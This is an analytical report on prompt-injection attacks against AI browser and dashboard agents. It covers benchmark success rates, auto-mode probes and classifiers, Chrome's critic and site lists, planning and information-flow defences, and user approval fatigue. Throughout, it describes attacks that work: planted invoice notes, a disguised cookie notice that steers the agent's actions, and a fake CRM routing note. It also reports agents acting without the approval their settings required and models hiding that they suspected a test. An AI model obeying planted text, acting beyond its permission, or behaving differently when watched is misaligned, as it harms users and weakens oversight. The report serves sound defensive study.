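With auto mode on, no attack broke any browser scenario on Opus 5. A test of 129 scenarios can still miss a rare weakness. If a share p of all such scenarios would break within ten attempts, the chance of seeing none break in a random sample of 129 is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about one scenario in 43, though it may be much lower or even zero. Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it would be wrong to count all 1,290 attempts as separate evidence and lower the limit to 0.23%.

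The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will meet. Nobody can check this, but there is reason to doubt it. Anthropic says in its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the browser attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried on newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, as seems likely, nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or auto mode, whereas a criminal attacking Cowork today would practise on the current version.

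In other respects the tests are harsher than real life. Shade had hundreds of attempts at scenarios it knew in advance. A malicious supplier usually doesn't know which agent will read the invoice, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice.

### How developers compare

Anthropic uses a benchmark run by Gray Swan to compare companies. The benchmark grew out of a public competition to hijack agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the American and British governments' AI institutes. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. The attacker tried to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or make an unintended payment. Gray Swan's set contained 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

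Each score below is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The Fable 5 score comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the rest come from the card.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
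| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The ranking among Anthropic's models is less consistent across tests. Sonnet 5 did worst of the Claude models here and best in the browser test. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the browser test a month later, it obeyed nearly 30% of attacks when it had no safeguards.

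Anthropic has an interest in publishing a table that its own models lead, but the test conditions don't obviously favour them. Anthropic says the Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while Gray Swan reached the others through their public services, which may have had some. The competition itself distorts the results more seriously, because people tailor their attacks to the models they target, and those models then score worse. Anthropic therefore warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable, and in the Fable 5.1 card it left out every model that the competitors had targeted.

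That later card uses a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Fable 5, probably because the new attacks are harder to resist. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

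Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when it was operating a screen, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. For someone deciding whether to let an agent into a dashboard, 4.1% is a better guide than the overall rate of 1.0%.

Cheaper models also tend to be easier to attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on this benchmark than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a screen. OpenAI's Terra and Luna, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, did worse than Sol. A company that picks a small model to save money on routine invoices may also be accepting a higher risk that an attack succeeds.

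Other developers seem to have published less. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing attack success rates, broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The Gray Swan benchmark fills part of the gap, but it tests models rather than products, so customers can't use it to compare ChatGPT's cloud browser or Gemini in Chrome with Cowork in auto mode.

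### How the rates have changed

Attacks succeeded much more often a year ago. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

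In February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. On a desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic was probably already using a set of 14. If the scenarios stayed the same, the number in which attacks succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5 in less than six months.

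Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports similar or better results on every injection test, but the card's summary also lists Opus 5.5 as more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests as a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusing a user who wants help with a crime is a different skill from ignoring instructions a stranger has put in an invoice, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

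It is unclear how far to trust the tests of Claude Fable 5.2, from November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might treat a strange invoice more carefully than it would in ordinary work. There is less reason to doubt Opus 5's low rates on these grounds, because it voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's examination of its internal workings found cases where it was aware of being tested but didn't say so.

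Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards can weaken its protection against these attacks, because the older Opus 4.8 answers the requests they block. In a coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.2 also hands blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The effect on dashboard work is probably small, since fewer than 10% of Fable 5.1's screen-based runs on the Gray Swan benchmark switched models, and switching did not raise the attacks' success rate there.

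### Whether the problem is nearly solved

After the July results, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. It contrasted the zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios with what OpenAI admitted in December 2025, that the problem may never be fully solved. The security expert Schneier (2026) made a more modest claim in the title *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* and called the chart of Gray Swan results "interesting".

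The Decoder's account gives the model too much credit. The attack success rate was also zero for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode, while 3.70% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without it. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 doesn't get Cowork's safeguards, so its risk depends on the safeguards it adds.

Outside researchers have repeatedly hijacked Anthropic's products and models, but mostly in other versions or settings. Zenity reported its attacks on Claude in Chrome months before Anthropic released Opus 5, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tested the extension before then. Tests that only plant text on web pages cannot find a flaw like ClaudeBleed, in which another extension sent the commands, so a low success rate in those tests doesn't rule out such flaws.

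Two tests involved Fable 5, a more recent model. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to summarise a software project that appeared to contain only a simple description. Material planted in the project could lead the agent to run untrusted code without asking. In ten runs, the agent refused twice after a closer look, and safety classifiers intervened in four. The researcher judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

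The other test is closer to the office manager's work. Reco, a security company, planted a fake routing note in a sales lead held in Salesforce, a customer-management service. Fable 5 had been told to treat such records as data and never obey them, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. The agent worked through commands rather than the screen, and one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but the attack used the kind of field that outsiders can often fill in.

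None of these researchers attacked Opus 5 in Cowork with auto mode on, so their findings don't contradict the zero result, but they make it unwise to assume the same result for other products. Stronger attackers may also get a different result. Gray Swan has since trained a better version of Shade for coding tests, and Anthropic says this version succeeds at high rates, though under conditions Anthropic calls highly permissive. The July card also had no results from a bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the latest model for rewards, because Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5.

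Even a very low success rate can produce victims, because attackers can easily resend the same text. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If agents at 100,000 companies read a malicious invoice, and that rate held for all of them, about 100 agents would follow its instructions. The actual number would depend heavily on the invoice, since most texts would probably fail against every agent and a few would work repeatedly.

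## Protections built around the model

Auto mode protects an agent by checking what it reads and what it is about to do. It stopped every browser attack on Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's July tests. Google and several research groups have built another kind of protection, which limits what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

### Checks on text and on actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the two checks work in the company's programming tool. A program called a probe scans each file, web page or command result before it enters the model's context. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning telling the model to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. A second program, the classifier, allows or blocks each risky action before it runs.

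The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the pages the agent has read, which keeps text planted in them away from it. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a deceived agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a command. A quick filter that errs towards blocking runs first, and slower reasoning then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to take over.

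Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real commands from its own staff. The quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed more dangerous actions than the filter alone. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

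In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, a programmer's request to clean up a proposed code change didn't cover overwriting the project's history. "Sort out Acme's invoices" is about as vague, and could seem to authorise much that the office manager never intended.

### Whether an attack must defeat both

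Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 system card that an attack "has to defeat both [the probe and the classifier] independently to succeed". Suppose the probe alone would miss 10% of planted texts, and the classifier alone would miss the actions resulting from 6% of all planted texts. If these failures were independent, 0.6% of attacks (0.1 × 0.06) would get past both. But if the texts that the probe misses also tend to lead to innocent-looking actions, as many as 6% could get through.

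Both checks will probably miss some of the same attacks, because one property of an attack can defeat both. An invoice might falsely state, in ordinary business language, that the payment made on the 1st settled Acme's bill, when that payment went to the landlord. The text contains no command for a probe to detect, and the office manager did ask the agent to match payments.

The probe in Claude Code only warns the model, which may still follow the text that the probe flagged. Anthropic concedes that an injection that takes over the agent might also get past the classifier. The hijacked agent writes the commands that the classifier judges, so the attacker has some control over how they look.

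The separation is weaker still in Claude in Chrome, where Anthropic's check on actions can use the latest screenshot. The check probably needs it because a click's coordinates, unlike most typed commands, don't show what the action will do. A click 1184 pixels from the left could save a note or delete a supplier. But the screenshot may include the planted text, so an attacker can try to influence both the agent and the check with the same words.

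Probes alone give uneven protection. In Anthropic's coding tests, they cut the number of scenarios where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded from 13 of 40 to 4, but for Mythos 5 the number rose from 8 to 11. With the classifier added, none of 720 attacks succeeded against auto mode in a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned. The programmer Willison wrote that he would love to believe this result. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later succeeded with attacks that were not in the test set and whose steps each looked reasonable by themselves. An attacker therefore faces two obstacles, but multiplying their failure rates would not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

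### Chrome's critic and its lists of sites

Google gives its action check even less information. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, assumes that the model planning the agent's steps will read hostile pages and may follow instructions in them. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

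Chrome's design also limits which origins a task may involve. The agent can read pages from origins on a read-only list. It can also click and type on pages from origins on a read-writable list. A gating function that never receives untrusted web content decides whether an origin is relevant enough to add. Chrome doesn't show the model an advertisement that loads in its own frame from an unlisted origin. Because a web address can carry stolen data, Chrome restricts the addresses the model composes to known, public ones.

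For the office manager's reconciliation, the accounting service would be read-writable, and her email might be read-only if suppliers send their invoices there. A planted request to type her bank balance into a form on another site would fail, because that site is on neither list. A planted request to reset a password could still succeed, because the agent is allowed to click on the accounting site and read her inbox. Only the critic or a request for her confirmation could then stop it.

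Parker says Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Gemini in Chrome could read an embedded page from another site. Google Cloud has since described the critic and the site limits as protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

Hiding unrelated frames also leaves much third-party content visible to the agent. Many websites run scripts from other companies, which can write content directly into the page, and the browser then treats that content as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, traced the origin of each element on 1,270 real web pages and found that the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Chrome's agent would read such an element as part of the page it had permission to read.

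Actions are harder for the critic to check on a dashboard than in a shop. Buying a television clearly doesn't serve a request to find a T-shirt, but pressing "Save" on an accounting page could be part of reconciling invoices. The critic needs a detailed enough description to distinguish the right "Save" from the wrong one, but each detail added from the page gives an attacker another place to insert text. In Zenity's August 2026 demonstration, Gemini deleted a customer's rented computers at Amazon, which suggests that the layers left gaps, at least in the version tested.

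### Planning before anyone reads the page

When an agent reads a page before choosing its next step, the page can influence that step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a planning model writes a complete program from the user's request without seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen, but only to answer questions written into the program, such as where the "Bank" link is or whether a cookie notice is in the way. Ordinary software runs the program and uses the answers to choose among its branches.

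For the reconciliation, the program might open each November invoice, ask for the amount and search the bank record for it. If exactly one payment has that amount, the program clicks "Match". Otherwise, it adds the invoice to a list for the office manager. A supplier can write anything in the notes, but he can't add a step that changes the bank details, because the model that reads his text can't write steps. Researchers call this property control flow integrity.

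The planner has never been shown the dashboard, so it has to predict what the menus are called, whether a notice will cover the list and what happens when a search returns nothing. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallback steps that a given run never used. If ten yes-or-no unknowns could each change the correct next step, the planner might have to provide for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

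Sometimes the next step depends on what the page shows. The accounting service might display a notice saying that Acme has replaced invoice 1041 with two smaller ones and asking the user to link them before matching anything. A person would read the notice and link the invoices, but a planner can do this only if its plan already covers that possibility.

Foerster and colleagues call this dependence on data the main limit of their design, but argue that many tasks depend on the page less than they seem to. In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) argue instead that every web task depends on the page, since the same click command may post a comment or reset a password, and only the site determines which.

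For dashboards, the evidence so far favours Villa and Tan. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, and counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt per task, the protected agent completed 28%.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same design on 400 WebArena tasks, a quarter of them in the benchmark's store-management dashboard. The design completed 13.2% of the tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 55.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the planner was GPT-5 and the unprotected agent used newer models. Even so, few businesses would accept such a large drop in completed tasks.

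A fixed program doesn't stop every attack either. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering because the attacker picks among steps the planner wrote. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's code nor checking with another model reliably prevented it.

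Choudhary and colleagues found a related weakness. The program asked the second model for the position of one post's upvote button, but in four of five runs, planted content led the model to return the position of another post's downvote button. In a bank record, the same trick could move a click from Acme's row to the landlord's.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control offers a way to let the agent read pages as it goes. Each piece of data gets a label, and the software carries the labels along whenever it copies or combines data. A label records whether an outsider could have written the data, called its integrity, and who may read it, called its confidentiality. When a program combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest label:

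- integrity: the result is trusted only if every input is trusted
- readers: R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, so only someone who may read every input may read the result

Security rules then refer to the labels. One common rule forbids untrusted data from influencing a sensitive action, and another forbids sending private data to anyone not on its list of readers. These rules apply however a planted instruction is worded, because the system doesn't have to judge whether the text is malicious.

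The labels spread quickly in a language model because its whole context has to take the strictest label of anything in it. Once the agent reads one supplier's note, every action it proposes afterwards counts as untrusted. Some designs delay this by showing the agent placeholders instead of outsiders' text and having a separate model, which cannot take actions, answer questions about the text.

All such designs need someone to identify which parts of a page come from outsiders. Hardly any websites provide that information today, and the main systems get it in different ways.

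### Who writes the labels

Prismata has a language model infer a label for each element of a page. The model works inwards from the outermost part of the page's code and labels each element before reading its contents. It can therefore use a heading such as "Customer reviews" to identify outsiders' text before reading any of it. Labels are final once set, and an inner element can never have more privileges than the one around it, so planted text can't gain extra privileges. Villa and Tan examined about 90,000 pieces of outsiders' content on real pages and found only 94 that enclosed something clickable with nothing before them to indicate that outsiders wrote them. Language models identified the content in that survey too, so the count is approximate.

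In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask website operators to write the labels into their pages, since only the operator knows which text came from a customer. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts. On those sites, SPIDES treats anything without a label as trusted and public. If the office manager lists her accounting company and the company never adds labels, SPIDES treats the supplier's notes as trusted, and the protection fails without any sign. If she leaves the company off the list, SPIDES treats her private data there as public and relaxes its rule on sensitive actions.

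Secure-CUA relies on rules that people write by hand for each website. Writing them is practical for a test on four sites but would be laborious for every vendor portal an agent might use. Secure-CUA's designers suggest generating the rules automatically, perhaps with Prismata's method.

Iqbal objects to that method because it makes security depend on a language model's judgement again. His system, INTACT, records which company's script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that text in one place can't influence a decision about another. In tests on 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could only trigger a request for the user's consent. Isolating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks. INTACT also trusts everything the site's own server delivers, which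 can include text written by outsiders, such as suppliers' invoices on an accounting site.

### One rule in the accounting dashboard

SPIDES's Trusted Action rule covers clicks, page changes and form submissions on a trusted site, because these may use the customer's account. The agent can perform them on its own only if nothing untrusted has entered its context or the action's inputs. Suppose the accounting company has labelled its pages correctly and Acme has hidden a line in the notes of invoice 1041 asking for new bank details.

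1. The agent opens the invoice. Its request came from the office manager and the menus came from the accounting company, so its context is trusted.
2. SPIDES replaces Acme's text with placeholders. The model reads "Amount: [var_1]" and "Notes: [var_2]", and the planted line stays out of its context.
3. The agent puts var_1 into the bank search box without learning the amount. A separate rule allows this, because the accounting service may already read that data.
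4. Two payments come up. To choose between them, the agent asks to see the notes. SPIDES reveals them and marks the whole context as untrusted.
5. The model obeys the planted line and tries to open the page for bank details. SPIDES stops the click and asks the office manager.

The rule works even if the model follows Acme's text, but it also stops the agent if the model ignores that text and tries to click "Match" on the right payment. The context never becomes trusted again, so even opening invoice 1042 now needs her approval. Over 40 invoices, she could get more approval requests than the number of clicks it would take to do the work herself. Starting each invoice with a fresh context would help, but any invoice whose notes the agent had to read would still need her approval.

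Secure-CUA can handle the fourth step without her. Before any model reads Acme's text, the agent writes a short program for its next action. The program might get the dates of the invoice and both payments from a separate model. If exactly one payment was made after the invoice, it would click "Match" beside that payment; otherwise, it would do nothing. Ordinary software runs the program. Acme's text can affect which branch runs, but no branch leads to the bank details. The agent writes a new program for each action, so it can adapt to the page in ways a plan for the whole task can't.

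Secure-CUA also hides outsiders' text from the model that finds the button on the screen, which prevents the kind of misdirected vote that Choudhary and colleagues produced. A proof shows that planted text can affect the agent only in ways the programs allow, provided that the labels are correct and the surrounding software is sound. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, so if Acme puts a false date on its invoice, the program may run exactly as written and still match the wrong payment.

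Prismata enforces a simpler rule, which limits the agent to the buttons its task needs. A model decides this for each button from the user's task, the button's text and the elements that enclose it. When the agent is reconciling invoices, the model should rule out "Add user". Prismata then removes the agent's means of pressing that button, and ordinary code rejects any attempt. The agent can still read the notes and press "Match", so a supplier could still argue for the wrong payment. Villa and Tan's guarantee does not cover attacks like this, which stay within what the task requires.

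### What the protection costs

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata | 0.7% (85.5% without it) | 29.9% | 26.6% | About 47% more in model charges |
| SPIDES, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 91% | About 86% | 1.84 approvals per completed task, on average across models |
| Secure-CUA | Not tested | 55.1% | 53.6% | About three times the running time |

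Each row comes from a different set of tasks, so the table shows what each system costs but can't rank them against one another.

The tests of Prismata used pop-ups that tried to lure the agent into clicking. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata's protection and 4.5% without it. The system handles only text, so an agent that works from screenshots would need a different version.

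Zverev and colleagues gave SPIDES a harsher test by replacing a model's choice with the attacker's whenever planted instructions reached it, so a well-trained model couldn't improve the result. The result of zero assumes a user who approves every harmless request and refuses every harmful one, and a tired office manager with 40 invoices to process would be less accurate.

SPIDES's effect on task completion varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra's completion rate fell from about 88% to 77%, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 58% to 67%. Without SPIDES, Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of Opus 5.5's work when it read passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept that text hidden. Model charges roughly doubled for all five models tested.

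The same experiments show that hiding text isn't enough. A simpler system called UCM also masks outsiders' content, but it passes short answers about that content, such as a number, back to the main model without restricting what happens next. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but when the attacker supplied false data instead, it failed 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Only six scenarios tested false data. For invoices, false data is the more natural attack, since a supplier only needs to write a wrong figure.

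Secure-CUA reduced task completion the least, by about 1.6 percentage points on average over 6,000 runs, but results varied widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 20 points in the store-management dashboard, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13 points in one setting. None of the runs included an attack, so the case for its security depends on the proof and on the accuracy of the hand-written labels. Tasks took about seven minutes on average, which matters little if the agent works overnight.

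### When the attacker and the data share a site

Wang and colleagues proposed SOPGuard, a defence that asks the user before the agent moves data from one origin to another. When Zverev and colleagues tried it on a harmless task that required carrying a product's name from one shopping site to another, it interrupted all 25 runs.

In another test, a private message on a social network contained a planted instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile on the same network. SOPGuard didn't intervene because the address never left the site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but stopped it from pressing "Save changes" because the message had made the agent's context untrusted.

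In the office manager's dashboard, Acme's notes, the company's bank balance and the button for changing its bank details all have the same origin, so neither Chrome's lists nor an allowlist can separate them. If invoices have a comment thread that suppliers can read, an attacker could plant a note telling the agent to post the balance in that thread, and no data would cross from one site to another.

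SPIDES should stop the agent from posting that comment after it has read the note. But its confidentiality labels list which websites can read the data, not which people. A private memo and a comment that Acme can open therefore get the same label, and a leak between two people on one site may pass the confidentiality check. Preventing that would require labels that list the people who can read each field, which is information the accounting company has but the browser doesn't.

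## When the agent stops to ask the user

SPIDES stops a doubtful click and asks the office manager. Its perfect score is based on the assumption that she always answers correctly. Commercial products also depend on her answers, but they ask about different things and at different times.

### A site, a plan, an action and a sign-in

A product may ask the office manager to approve a site, which lets the agent open it and sometimes act there. It may show her a plan of the work, ask about a single action such as sending a message, or ask her to sign in.

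None of these approvals implies the others. A user who lets the agent open the accounting site hasn't yet agreed to what it should do there. If she approves a plan to match November's invoices, she hasn't chosen between two payments of 1,250.00 that nobody has looked at yet. And signing in so the agent can read invoices doesn't mean she agrees to everything else the session allows.

Site permissions cover different things in different products. In Claude in Chrome, "Always allow actions on this site" covers opening the site and most of what the agent does there. ChatGPT's site permission covers only access, and OpenAI says that important actions still need their own approval. A user who switches products could easily permit more than she meant to by clicking a familiar-looking button.

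### Claude in Chrome's three modes

In "Manually approve" mode, Claude drafts a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out on its own, but asks again before departing from it or doing something sensitive, such as downloading a file.

"Automatically approve" is the extension's auto mode. If the safety check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions. "Automatically approve" is the default in the Cowork side panel. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) extends that default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

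Anthropic also says the agent needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. Other actions are off limits whatever the user says, including making purchases or permanent deletions, creating accounts, and carrying out instructions from emails or web content.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent. If "Skip all approvals" means that Claude never pauses, it can't also ask before it grants an authorisation. Perhaps a separate rule makes it stop, but Anthropic doesn't explain what enforces that rule. If only the model's training does, an invoice that fools the model could also lead it to break the rule. The permissions guide first describes manual mode as asking before each action, then describes a single approval for a whole plan. Anthropic's safety page forbids Claude to enter sensitive data, while the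 permissions guide allows it with consent.

The office manager can't tell from the wording whether "Add user" counts as creating an account, or whether recording that a payment settles an invoice counts as a financial transaction. She would have to try them to find out.

Settings can also behave differently from their labels. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in late May and early June. They set a connector in Claude's chat app to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. It explained that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user couldn't prevent this without blocking the tool.

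### How ChatGPT and Gemini ask

ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before it opens a new website. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. With "Always allow", it opens any site without asking, which OpenAI advises against. The user can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. Like an allowlist, "Auto approve" presumably wouldn't stop an attack hidden in the notes on invoice 1041.

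ChatGPT also asks in the chat before an action that would be hard to reverse or would commit the user financially, legally or otherwise. The user can take over the browser from a phone or computer when ChatGPT gets stuck or when she prefers to do a step herself. These controls improve on the retired ChatGPT agent. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that agent's remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without approval, although ChatGPT needed approval to open Gmail through a connector.

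Google's Gemini in Chrome may hand the browser back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google says Gemini is meant to ask for confirmation before it starts a task, sends messages, changes the user's data or submits a form. Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026) reports that Gemini on the Mac stops at logins and payments and asks before other sensitive actions.

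Some of these safeguards are firmer than others. According to a Google statement quoted by 9to5Google, Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list before its agent opens a banking or medical site, so the decision to ask the user doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause". A fixed list of addresses can't identify which "Save" button on a dashboard moves money.

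Reconciling invoices would also be tiresome if Gemini followed Google's list strictly. Every match changes the company's data, so Gemini would have to ask the user at least 40 questions to reconcile 40 invoices.

### Whether the user knows what she is approving

Before the office manager approves an action, she needs to know what the agent will submit, who will receive it and whether she can undo it. Many prompts leave this out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.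 The equivalent in a dashboard is a request to approve a click on "Save" that doesn't show the form.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that approval prompts across products often give users little information about what they are approving. Previews of edited files and outlines of plans are the most informative, but most prompts show only a raw command on a single line, and some contain only a request to allow the action.

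Adding detail helps up to a point. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip the agent's displayed reasoning because there is too much of it or it takes too long to read. One thought that following it closely would make the user "more of a maintainer of AI". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports from three user studies with a computer-use agent that people's criteria for a correct result are subjective and change. For example, an office manager may not realize she has a rule for part-payments until she sees the agent apply a different one.

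Gemini on the Mac makes temporary copies of the files it changes, and deletes the copies when a new task starts or after 24 hours. Copies on her Mac can't reverse a change at the accounting company, and the browser has no general way to tell whether that company offers an undo.

Clear prompts don't guarantee effective supervision either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt stated in plain language the data, recipient or amount involved.

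Some participants decided on every action. For others, a model allowed eight actions and asked the user about the other ten. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
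| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven out-of-task actions to the user, and people approved them 46% of the time. Those who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" (114 times out of 140), then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the others.

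Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the rest, and only the difference between the rule-setting group and the group that decided everything remained significant after statistical correction. Not every approval was a mistake, since a person can decide on the spot that $12 of travel insurance is a good idea. But if an agent keeps proposing extras, users will evidently accept many of them.

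### Approval fatigue

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% in a count published in August 2026. The company takes this as a sign that users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of them were for harmless commands.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers refused six that the classifier allowed, and both allowed 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands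 early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not risking their own projects, so careful owners would probably do better. Anthropic also had a new default to justify. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over longer periods among people who review code changes written by agents. Of those whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient. They also scrutinised less, which the paper interprets as a sign of habit more than of well-founded trust.

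Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers when they decided on every action. They saw only 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and should have refused more than a third of them. A person who sees one bad request among dozens of good ones has less reason to stay alert, and invoice work looks much more like that than like Yan's study.

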